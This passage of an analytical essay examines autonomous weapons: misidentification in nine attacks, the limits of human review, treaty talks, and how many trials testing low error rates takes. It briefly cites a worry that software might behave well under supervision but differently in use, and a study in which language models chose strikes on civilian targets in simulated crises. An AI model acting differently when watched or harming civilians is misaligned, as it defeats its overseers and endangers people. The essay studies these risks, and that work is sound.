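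Parts of the ICRC's case could weaken as software improves. In its paper, the ICRC finds it "difficult to envisage" combat situations in which using these weapons against people would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law, but good test results could change that prediction. Other objections do not depend on accuracy. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) argues that autonomous weapons infringe basic human-rights obligations, in policing as well as in war. In a working paper from August 2026, the ICRC raises the same concern about policing, where the law permits force only as a last resort and when absolutely necessary. A weapon that correctly identified a wanted person every time could still break that rule by shooting someone whom officers could have arrested.

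## What human judgment would have to do

Most proposals for limiting autonomous weapons, including the ICRC's, rely partly on human judgment. But people were already involved in all nine attacks compared here.

| Attack | Who or what classified the target | Time to decide | Evidence that could have exposed the mistake | Check that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Crew members | Under 4 minutes | Correct height and IFF code on the ship's consoles | An adviser passed on a report without looking at his own screen |
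| Umm Hajul, 1991 | A captain using a thermal sight | 7 minutes from first to last shots | Other crews recognised American vehicles | Their doubts did not stop the shooting |
| Black Hawks, 1994 | Two pilots, by eye | No need for haste | IFF signals received by the AWACS | The AWACS crew and the pilots did not share what they knew |
| Tornado, 2003 | Patriot software | 10 seconds to 3 minutes, depending on the account | Very little within the crew's reach | An IFF query that got no reply |
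| F/A-18, 2003 | Patriot software | Seconds after the launchers were ready | The speed of the track | Nobody looked at the speed |
| Flight 752, 2020 | An operator with a misaligned radar | Under 5 minutes | The airliner's clearance to depart | The rule to wait for an order |
| Kabul, 2021 | A team watching drone video | About 8 hours | A child visible on the video | The team's own review of its evidence |
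| Gettysburg, 2024 | A crew with a faulty IFF set | Minutes | Friendly symbols seen elsewhere in the group | A ceasefire order that came too late |
| Minab, 2026 | An old database entry | Years | Satellite images and the school's website | Updates to the database and a last check of the images |

In eight of these cases, someone decided to attack. In the F/A-18 case, an officer gave an order without realising that it would launch a missile. A rule that a person must approve every attack would therefore have prevented at most one of them.

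More time did not reliably help, as Kabul and Minab show. In most of the cases, the correct information existed nearby but did not reach the person deciding, or reached someone who did not look at it. The Tornado case is the clearest exception.

General advice to be more sceptical of machines would have helped the Patriot crews but not the crew of the Vincennes, who would have done better to believe their computers. People therefore need a way to tell which readings are sound.

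The table includes only failures, so it cannot show how often human checks work. Successful checks rarely lead to an inquiry, but some are on record. A third Patriot battery looked at the flight data and did not fire on the other F/A-18, and in 1991 a gunner noticed hot wheels and called out to hold fire.

### The CNA study of civilian casualties

CNA (2018), a non-profit research organisation that works for the US Navy, argues that the debate on autonomous weapons concentrates too much on the moment when someone pulls the trigger. Its study, by Larry Lewis, found that misidentification led to about half of the civilian casualties that American forces caused in Afghanistan. Attacks aimed at civilians by mistake were just as common a cause as civilians being near a real target, which people often assume is the main one. Friendly fire in Iraq in 2003 also often came from misidentification.

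In May 2011, soldiers at an outpost in Kunar province saw figures digging on a nearby ridge. The enemy had attacked the outpost every day for a week, and one figure seemed to have a weapon slung over the back. None wore a headscarf, so the soldiers assumed they were men. The figures were girls cutting grass with metal sickles and using their headscarves to carry it. The attack on the girls killed one and wounded four. In another case, a sniper shot a man who had climbed out of a ditch holding something that looked like a weapon. Afghan police posted with the sniper team then realised that he was a local farmer.

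Hours of watching did not prevent a mistaken attack in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, in February 2010. A drone crew followed two vehicles, later joined by a third, for about three and a half hours because it believed they were coming to attack American troops. By the end, the vehicles had moved away and were about 12 kilometres from the troops. Image analysts watching the same video at another site often gave less threatening descriptions than the ones the drone crew passed on, and they had reported children. But the analysts had no direct link to the troops on the ground, who decided to attack and never heard about the children. Helicopters attacked the vehicles and stopped only when the pilots saw people running in the bright clothes typical of Afghan women. The attack caused 23 civilian casualties.

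CNA concludes that having a person at the trigger does not guarantee a good decision, and that human control should be spread over the whole targeting process. It uses the 2003 shootdown of an F/A-18 to show where people could have intervened earlier. Planners had put Patriot units in the area without setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft. An AWACS had reported both jets as friendly, but nobody matched its tracks to Patriot's. The Army had not trained operators to do this, and they did not discuss their decision with a higher headquarters that might have known more. A different choice at any of these points could have saved the pilot without requiring a better decision in the last few seconds.

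The study's main evidence that this approach works comes from Afghanistan after 2009. Orders issued in 2007 and 2008 had failed to reduce the most serious incidents. In May 2009 an attack at Bala Balouk killed at least 26 civilians by American estimates, and the new commander, General Stanley McChrystal, changed how forces planned operations. Before entering an area, they studied what normal civilian activity looked like there and put snipers in key positions, so that troops in trouble would have less need for artillery or bombs. Soldiers then had fewer decisions to make under pressure. Civilian casualties from the coalition's attacks fell, with no apparent loss of effectiveness or rise in the coalition's own casualties.

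That is encouraging, but CNA gives no figures for the decline and does not separate the effect of planning from other changes in the war. Much of the evidence also comes from earlier reports that Lewis wrote or helped write.

A comparison of drones and piloted aircraft in Afghanistan supports the same argument. Drones had ten times the rate of civilian-casualty incidents, despite their excellent cameras and precise weapons. The study attributes this to a complicated chain of command, poor information sharing, and a belief that such precise machines needed less careful procedures. It limits the finding to the period studied. Drones and piloted aircraft may also have flown different kinds of missions, which would explain some of the gap.

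CNA recommends that governments stop concentrating on human control as such and measure how often weapons attack the wrong target. It also recommends introducing autonomous weapons first where civilians are rare or easy to recognise, such as under water, and moving to harder environments only after learning from the easier ones. If autonomous weapons made fewer mistakes than the alternatives, the law might require armed forces to use them.

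The strong case for earlier checks does not justify dropping the last one. At Minab, a final look at a recent image could still have saved the school, even though the wider process had failed for years. Planners also cannot know in advance whether the vehicle a weapon finds two hours after launch will be an ambulance. CNA's own examples include pilots who stopped an attack because of what they could see.

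### Experiments on following a machine's advice

Laboratory experiments show how easily people give up a correct judgment. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor instruments in a simulated cockpit. Students without a computer aid responded correctly to 97% of events. Those with an aid that was usually right responded correctly to only 59% of the events it failed to announce. When the aid's recommendation contradicted the instruments, which the students knew were always correct, they followed the aid about 65% of the time.

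In *Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) briefly showed volunteers pictures marked as enemies or civilians. The volunteers then had to remember how a given picture had been marked and decide whether to attack. A robot gave advice that was in fact random. When it disagreed with the volunteers, they changed their minds in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than chance.

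Knowing a little about AI may not protect people from relying on it too much. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from a person or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most. A short training course could therefore increase people's confidence more than their skill.

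None of these experiments tested serving soldiers doing their own jobs. Soldiers have more training than students, but they are also under more stress and have less time. Random advice is also an extreme case, since it is often sensible to follow software that is right 95% of the time. The experiments are better evidence that people can fail to catch software's mistakes than of how often a trained crew would.

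### Conditions for useful judgment

A reviewer improves a list of targets only by rejecting wrong targets more often than right ones. Suppose software proposes 100 targets, ten of them wrong. A reviewer who rejects eight of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones leaves two wrong targets among about 88, or 2.3%. A reviewer who rejects one in five at random leaves eight among 80, or 10%, the same share as before. A force therefore cannot use its reviewers' rejection rate to prove that they exercise judgment.

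To do better than chance, the reviewer needs evidence that does not come from the machine's classification. Suppose three people check a target and each would catch half of all mistakes. If they use separate sources, one mistake in eight gets past all three. If they all read the same wrong database entry, adding the second and third person may achieve nothing. The ground commander who approved the Apache attack in 1991 was a useless second check for the same reason. A reviewer of a vehicle strike might need a second sensor, a recent picture from another angle, or a call to the unit responsible for the area.

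Operators need time to obtain that evidence and think about it, so a limit on the number of decisions matters as much as the deadline for each one. If one operator supervises 20 drones and each proposes a target every two minutes, ten proposals arrive per minute, leaving six seconds for each. Adding a confirmation button does not give the operator more time. The force has to slow the drones down, add operators or let each drone propose fewer targets.

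Very reliable software creates a different difficulty. If one proposal in 1,000 is wrong and an operator reviews 50 a day, a mistake comes up about once every 20 days. By then the operator will have approved hundreds of correct targets and may no longer be checking carefully. Realistic training with planted errors would help, though operators who know they are being trained are likely to be more alert than usual.

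Operators also have to know when the equipment is faulty. The people on watch on the Gettysburg did not know that their IFF was failing, and the Patriot units in Kuwait did not know about the false tracks in Jordan. Crews need more specific information than a general warning that the system sometimes makes mistakes. If they know that aircraft have stopped answering since the last change of watch, for example, they can treat silence as weaker evidence that an aircraft is hostile.

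Finally, anyone who recognises a mistake must be able to stop the attack without first having to persuade others. At Umm Hajul several people had identified the vehicles correctly, and in the Red Sea the shooting did not stop immediately after a call to stop. Letting any qualified observer order a short pause would have helped in both cases. Such pauses would sometimes be mistaken, and a mistaken pause during a missile attack could let a missile sink a ship, so the rule suits a slow search for ground targets better than the defence of a fleet.

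### When there is no time to judge each target

A missile that flies at 700 metres per second and is first detected 28 kilometres away arrives in 40 seconds. A crew could press a button in that time, but could hardly call another ship, compare the answers and still leave the interceptor time to intercept the missile. CNA cites supersonic sea-skimming missiles as an example of threats against which automatic identification improves the defence.

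People can still decide when to switch the automatic mode on and off, which directions it covers and what kinds of object it may attack. Those decisions can meet all the conditions, because a crew can make them before the missile appears. The crew has to revise them when the situation changes, because settings that suit a missile attack may be wrong an hour later, if most approaching objects are then friendly aircraft.

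Once a drone has lost its radio link, nobody can send it a warning about a fault or call it back, so the only human judgment is the one made before launch. That judgment might be adequate for an attack on warships in a small area of sea within ten minutes. Over a town, where people and vehicles move about, the information behind it would soon be out of date. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also warn of weapons that act on faulty sensors before an operator can override them. A working radio link would not help in that case.

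Acting quickly is sometimes a choice, and nothing about the building in Minab required a decision within seconds. In March 2026 Admiral Cooper of Central Command said that AI could cut work that had taken hours or days to seconds, and that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026). Even if both statements are true, the people making those decisions may have too little time to find an old error.

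### The Pentagon's rule

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, DoDD 3000.09, requires designers to make sure that the people who command or operate a weapon can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to its attacks. The American government prefers this phrase to "meaningful human control", which many campaigners use. The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each target. Hepworth and colleagues were still citing the 2023 version in 2026.

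Leaving the level open is reasonable, because a ship under missile attack and a drone over a town need different rules. But the phrase describes what the design allows, and most of the failures in the table happened during use.

Hepworth and colleagues think that "control" assumes too much detailed supervision, and propose "meaningful human command" instead. Many Western armies already practise mission command, in which a commander states the purpose of an operation, sets limits and the acceptable risk, and lets subordinates decide how to carry it out. The proposal extends this to machines. It fits CNA's argument for deciding more in advance, and is more realistic than asking one person to steer a whole swarm. But mission command depends on trusting a subordinate's competence at the task. Lieutenants usually know when they are in unfamiliar country, whereas recognition software can report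 high confidence in a wrong identification.

### The treaty talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose 128 member countries decide by consensus. The CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Rolling Text* (2025) used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". By July 2026 the group's draft was more specific. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), it called for oversight by a "responsible chain of command", so that a person could assess whether an attack complied with the law. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) praised the draft's practical guidance on human control and its requirement that the operation of these weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

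The group adopted a weaker report on 4 September. It still says that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment, but Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the four requirements praised by the ICRC disappeared after Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes. The loss matters because an operator who cannot predict when a weapon will fail, or find out why it chose a target, has little basis for judging its next choice.

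Countries also read the remaining words differently. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting, Russia accepts that human control is important but wants each state to choose its form. That would allow a state to count a twenty-second glance at each name as control. At the same meeting, Austria complains that a few delegations had important paragraphs deleted at the last minute. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey says the text should not be read as requiring constant, direct human control. This reading is defensible, since constant control would rule out the automatic defence of a ship.

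The review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without an agreement to negotiate a treaty. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed negotiations. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that at about two in the morning on the last night, the draft proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, after Russian objections, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. Løvold works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, but the Associated Press reports the same outcome in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Countries will work on a possible accord until 2028, and NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) says that its rules could be binding or optional. The UN's disarmament chief,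 Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass could be seen as half empty.

A binding treaty on autonomous weapons might leave out much of what went wrong at Minab. Maven is a decision-support system, so a rule that applies only when a weapon selects its own target may not cover it. In 2018, CNA recommended that the talks include such software.

### The Anthropic dispute and the US-China statements

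The Pentagon and Anthropic, whose model Claude is part of Maven, fell out in early 2026 over how the military could use the company's technology. New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait* (2026) describes a dispute about fully automated weapons that could make fatal decisions without human input. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued the department and other federal agencies, as DefenseScoop reported in March.

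A supplier can refuse to let its software choose targets and fire without a person, which is a real limit if the contract holds. But that limit would not have protected the school in Minab, because the military says people made the final decisions. To address such mistakes, a contract would also have to cover how old the data may be, how many targets each person reviews and what happens when the software raises an alert. The armed forces can fairly object to a company setting such rules, since commanders are responsible for the attacks and the company may know little about the circumstances. That is a reason for governments to write the rules themselves.

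The United States and China have so far said less than that. After President Trump and President Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026) reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. According to Thorbecke (2026) in *The AI arms race has a new front*, China's account said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Neither statement specifies how much time, information or authority the humans involved must have.

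## What testing could show

Both the ICRC and the Pentagon want autonomous weapons to be reliable. Testing can partly show whether they are, but measuring rare mistakes takes a very large number of trials, and the results apply only to conditions like those of the test.

### How many trials a low error rate takes

Suppose a weapon wrongly flags a share *p* of the harmless objects it looks at. If testers show it *n* harmless objects and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no mistakes is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for small error rates the limit is roughly

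*p* = 3/*n*

After 300 trials without a mistake, testers can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. The rate must be below 1 in 2,100 in a place where one object in 100 is an enemy and at most 5% of engagements may be wrong. To show that with the same confidence, testers need about 6,300 trials without a mistake, or about 10,000 trials if one mistake occurs.

| Error rate to rule out | Trials needed with no mistakes | Trials needed with one mistake |
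|---|---|---|
| 1 in 21 | 63 | 100 |
| 1 in 2,100 | 6,300 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 21,000 | 63,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 790,000 | 2.4 million | 3.7 million |

A good weapon can easily fail such a test. If its true error rate is 1 in 4,200, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of completing 6,300 trials without a mistake. Even at 1 in 21,000, the chance is 74%. A bad weapon can also pass by luck. One with an error rate of 1 in 2,100 has a 5% chance of a clean result in a single test, but about a 50% chance of at least one clean result if its maker runs the test 14 times. Testers therefore have to report every attempt, not only the best one.

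Measuring the wrong-engagement share directly would still take a large test. Sixty engagements without a mistake would show that the share is below 5%, but if one object in 100 is an enemy and the weapon finds 90% of them, testers would have to show it about 6,700 objects to get 60 engagements.

Testers also need 6,300 trials for each set of conditions, because recognition software that works in one place can fail in another. Four kinds of terrain, three kinds of weather, and day and night make 24 combinations, or about 150,000 trials. If testers instead spread 6,300 trials over all 24 combinations and see no errors, each combination gets about 260 trials, enough to show only that its error rate is below about 1 in 90.

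### Repeated trials and new software

The 3/*n* rule assumes that trials are independent, which they seldom are. In the National Physical Laboratory's street test, NeoFace made no false matches in about 4,000 walks at a strict threshold. If every walk counts as a trial, the upper limit on the false-match rate is about 1 in 1,300. But about 400 volunteers made those walks, and one person's repeated walks are not independent. If each volunteer counts as one trial, the limit rises to about 1 in 130. The right figure is somewhere in between.

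Trials can also miss a fault if they all share a condition that nobody thought to vary. The F-22s' computers shut down when the aircraft crossed the international date line, a fault that no number of flights on one side of the line would have revealed.

A clean test record also applies only to the version of the software that was tested. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual on testing AI-enabled systems, warns that training on the same data twice can produce different models. An update that fixes one error may therefore introduce another. If a force updated its software every week and wanted 6,300 new trials of each version, it would have to run 900 trials a day.

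Recordings make this more feasible, because testers can run the new version on stored sensor data, as the National Physical Laboratory did when it tested a second product on its old video. However, a recording can't show where the new version would have steered the weapon or how a crew would have reacted. It also stops being a fair test once developers have used it to correct their software, so the manual requires testers to keep an independent set of test data that the developers never see, and to add to it over time.

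### What a test would need

The cases in the record suggest what testers should include.

| What the test needs | Failure it would address | How testers could include it |
|---|---|---|
| Friends and civilians in realistic numbers | Patriot in 2003, with 41,000 friendly sorties and nine enemy missiles | Make most objects harmless, and some of them similar to targets |
| Broken IFF and data links | The Gettysburg in 2024 | Introduce faults without telling the crew |
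| Stale data | The school in Minab | Plant outdated entries in the target list |
| Bad weather and unfamiliar terrain | Maven in snow and jungle | Use places missing from the training images |
| Deception | Camouflage and decoys in Ukraine | Pay a separate team to fool the weapon |
| Tired or frightened crews | The Vincennes in 1988 | Test late in a long watch, after a simulated attack |
| The person and machine together | The Patriot crews of 2003 | Score the final decision as well as the software's label |

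Each condition except the one in the last row can be either normal or difficult, which makes 64 combinations. At 6,300 trials each, testing them all would take about 400,000 trials. Engineers often test only enough combinations to cover every pair of conditions, which here takes six. That would catch a weapon that fails when IFF is broken and the crew is tired. It could miss a failure that needs three or four problems at once, and the Gettysburg had at least that many.

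Testers have often neglected the crew. Hawley found that those who tested Patriot's revised software after the 2003 shootdowns concentrated on hardware and software. The Army officially treated soldiers' performance as a support issue, separate from system performance, and testers thought questionnaires could mostly cover it. Questionnaires are a poor way to discover problems the crew don't know they have. Some of the human errors of 2003 had begun to appear in earlier Patriot tests, but officials tended to dismiss them as isolated training issues to fix later, and most went unfixed.

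Test results also depend on which crew takes the test. An Army evaluation concluded that the revised software required more operator training than the Army's standard provided. A test with only an expert crew would have hidden that problem. Testing both expert and ordinary crews would show how much of the error rate depends on training.

### The Pentagon's rules

The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (DoDD 3000.09, 2023) covers much of this list. It requires realistic tests against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". A weapon that cannot complete its attack within the intended time and area must stop or ask an operator for input. Changes made after the first operational tests require new testing to check that they have not weakened critical safety features. The services must also watch for changes in the operating environment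 that call for more tests.

The directive sets no maximum error rate. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission, and it assigns a senior official to oversee work on minimum standards of risk and reliability. Scharre (2023) points out that the earlier version said testing would "ensure" that weapons worked as intended, whereas the new one says it will "provide sufficient confidence", which is a softer requirement. The new wording is more accurate, since no finite number of trials can rule out a mistake. But it means little until someone states the error rate and the level of confidence, for example 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 2,100.

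Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before the weapons enter service. Substantial changes to the algorithms, targets or surroundings require a new approval. But this review does not apply to operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks. Patriot, which has shot down friendly aircraft, could be exempt because its automatic mode seems to fit that description. Exempt weapons must still follow the testing rules. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

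The 2024 manual requires testers to evaluate the human-machine team, including whether users recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. Testers must also detect "data drift", meaning that the data in use no longer resembles the training data, and support returning to an earlier version of the software. The manual does not apply to generative AI because test methods for it are not mature enough. This excludes language models such as Claude, which is part of Maven.

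### The test office after the 2025 cuts

Rules like these depend on people who can check whether the services have followed them. Congress created DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, in 1983 after scandals over poorly tested weapons. For autonomous weapons under its oversight, the office approves the plans for operational tests and judges whether the results are good enough.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office to cut its civilian staff to 30, saying a review had found redundant and non-essential functions. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that he expected to save $300 million a year. The office had 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled, though Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) puts the number of civilians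 at 82.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. The remaining staff had more work than they could handle, and some had to oversee weapons outside their expertise. Ending work on a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months.

A letter from Senator Warren's office (2026) says that the number of programmes under the test office's oversight fell from 265 to 173. There were about two programmes per civilian post before the cuts and almost six after. In February 2026, only 15 of roughly 110 "middle tier" programmes, which take a faster route into service, were under its oversight. Staff worried that the services might use this route to avoid some tests. Warren is a Democratic critic of the cuts, but these figures come from GAO. They do not show how many of the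 programmes without oversight are autonomous weapons.

The directive requires the services to test autonomous weapons whether or not DOT&E oversees them, so the cuts do not cancel any tests. But without that oversight, a service that wants a weapon quickly has more say in judging whether it works. In December 2025, GAO found that the test policies covering most weapons spending largely left out practices such as involving testers early and testing repeatedly during development. Those practices matter especially for software that changes often.

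Outsiders now have less information too. Terrill (2026) reports in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that the office removed all its public reports from its website. Outsiders could once read the office's 2018 findings on Patriot there, for example.

### Public tests as a model

Armed forces could have autonomous weapons tested independently, as face recognition is. NIST and the National Physical Laboratory test several companies' products on the same images and publish the results, including bad ones such as a police algorithm's high false-match rate for black women.

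A military laboratory could keep a secret collection of images of tanks, ambulances and buses and run each manufacturer's software on it. The laboratory could publish the number of trials, the general conditions and whether the software met a stated limit. It could give the details to a parliamentary committee instead of publishing them, because an enemy might use the results for each type of weather to choose when to attack.

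This would still test only one part of the weapon. A laboratory testing face recognition with good photographs, for example, would not have discovered that some police officers upload blurred ones.

### Two benchmarks for military AI

*REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark meant to test more than recognition. The benchmark, funded by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, breaks broad principles such as "responsible" and "reliable" into 135 things a computer can measure in a simulation. It gives a system a readiness score based on the difficulty of the tasks it passed, and a separate "confidence" figure that is the share of tasks passed.

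They tried it on a simulated drone that searched for military targets, such as a mobile radar, in 215 configurations. The drone was good at recognising both civilians and enemies, and it usually completed its mission. But it was bad at holding back from marking targets near bystanders, even in easy configurations, a problem that a test of recognition alone would have missed. The paper concludes that nobody should deploy this drone where bystanders are likely.

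The readiness score can rise when a system fails a task, because the score is the difficulty of the easiest task the system passed. In the paper's example, a system that passes three tasks scores 30. If it fails the easiest one, its score rises to 50, and only the confidence figure falls, from 100% to about 66%. The number of runs is also small. Even 215 runs without a mistake would show only that the error rate was below about 1 in 72. Diller and colleagues also acknowledge that a simulation cannot test whether a physical off-switch works.

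Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, tested language models on decisions about what to attack. Three models played countries in 90 simulated crises of 14 turns each, and he counted their strikes on purely civilian targets.

| Model | Simulations with a civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 67% | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o | about 33% | 1.50 |
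| Gemini-2.5 | 17% | 0.90 |

The models chose these strikes from a list of 30 actions, so the strikes were not misidentifications. Half of the actions involved force, which may have encouraged attacks, and no people played the same scenario for comparison. The models are also old, and nobody had adapted them for military use. The results are therefore weak evidence about the systems that armed forces use today.

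The method is more useful than the specific numbers it produced. It showed a nearly fourfold difference between models in the same scenario. It also showed the models' choices getting worse over time, as the expected number of civilian casualties per strike on a civilian or dual-use target (one with both military and civilian uses) rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. A test that stopped after four turns would have made the models look safer than they were.

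### An enemy who adapts

Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, argue that testing cannot make autonomous weapons reliably controllable, because "we cannot measure what we do not know to measure". They worry that conditions will drift from the training data, and that software might behave well under supervision but differently in use. They offer imagined scenarios and no measurements. The worry about supervision applies more to a planning system that could detect that it is being tested than to a program that only labels vehicles. But conditions have already drifted from the training data in Ukraine, where Maven encountered snow and tanks that had been damaged.

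An enemy can also make test results misleading. The 3/*n* rule applies only if the objects in war resemble a random sample of those in the test. Suppose a program mistakes one harmless truck in 10,000 for a rocket launcher because of an unusual arrangement of pipes on its roof. A test with 6,300 random trucks would miss this error slightly more often than not. An enemy who discovers the error can fix the same arrangement of pipes to 100 empty trucks, and the weapon will waste a missile on each. The manual requires testers to try deliberate deception, which will find some of these weaknesses but not all.

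This objection is strong against a weapon cleared by testing for use anywhere, but weaker against one with narrow limits. If half the objects in an area of open sea are enemy ships, a false-positive rate of 1 in 21 keeps wrong engagements to about 5%, and 63 error-free trials can demonstrate that rate. A ten-minute mission also gives the enemy less time to prepare a trick. Under the directive, commanders are supposed to use weapons in ways consistent with their testing. But a commander under pressure may be tempted to exceed the limits, so a weapon that switches itself off outside the permitted area is a stronger safeguard than an instruction.

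Monitoring can catch some of what the tests missed. If a weapon with a claimed error rate of 1 in 2,100 makes two mistakes among its first 100 harmless objects, the claim is almost certainly wrong for those conditions, because the chance of at least two mistakes at the claimed rate is only about 1 in 900. A force could agree in advance to suspend the weapon after such a result.

But someone has to discover the mistakes. A drone that destroys itself and its target may leave little evidence, and after Minab, commanders reportedly never ordered the final stage of the usual damage assessment. Monitoring real attacks also means learning from people's deaths. A better first step is to run the software on surveillance flights that cannot fire, record what it would have attacked, and have people check those targets later. This can provide thousands of realistic trials, although an enemy may save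 its best tricks for weapons that can fire.

### Counting incidents

Monitoring is much more useful if units share what they find. A system for reporting near misses could have warned the Patriot units in Kuwait in 2003 about the false tracks that a battery in Jordan had reportedly seen.

A useful report would record the software version, the conditions, how the system identified the object, what the crew did and what the object turned out to be. It should include cases in which a person stopped a wrong attack, because they reveal software errors that a count of deaths would miss. The force also has to publish totals, because without them an error rate can't be calculated from a count of two Patriot shootdowns.

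The directive requires DOT&E to set standards for collecting data after a weapon enters service, but it does not require anyone to publish the results. London's police publish enough figures for critics to calculate an error rate. Armed forces have better reasons for secrecy, since a detailed list of failures could show an enemy how to cause more of them. They would reveal much less if they published only yearly totals of attacks, confirmed mistakes and near misses for each type of weapon, after a delay.

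Publication could also discourage honest reporting, because a unit that records every near miss will look worse than one that records none. A force can reduce that problem by logging the software's decisions automatically and by not punishing crews who report their own errors. Even so, the counts would probably be too low at first, and a rise in reported incidents might only reflect better reporting.
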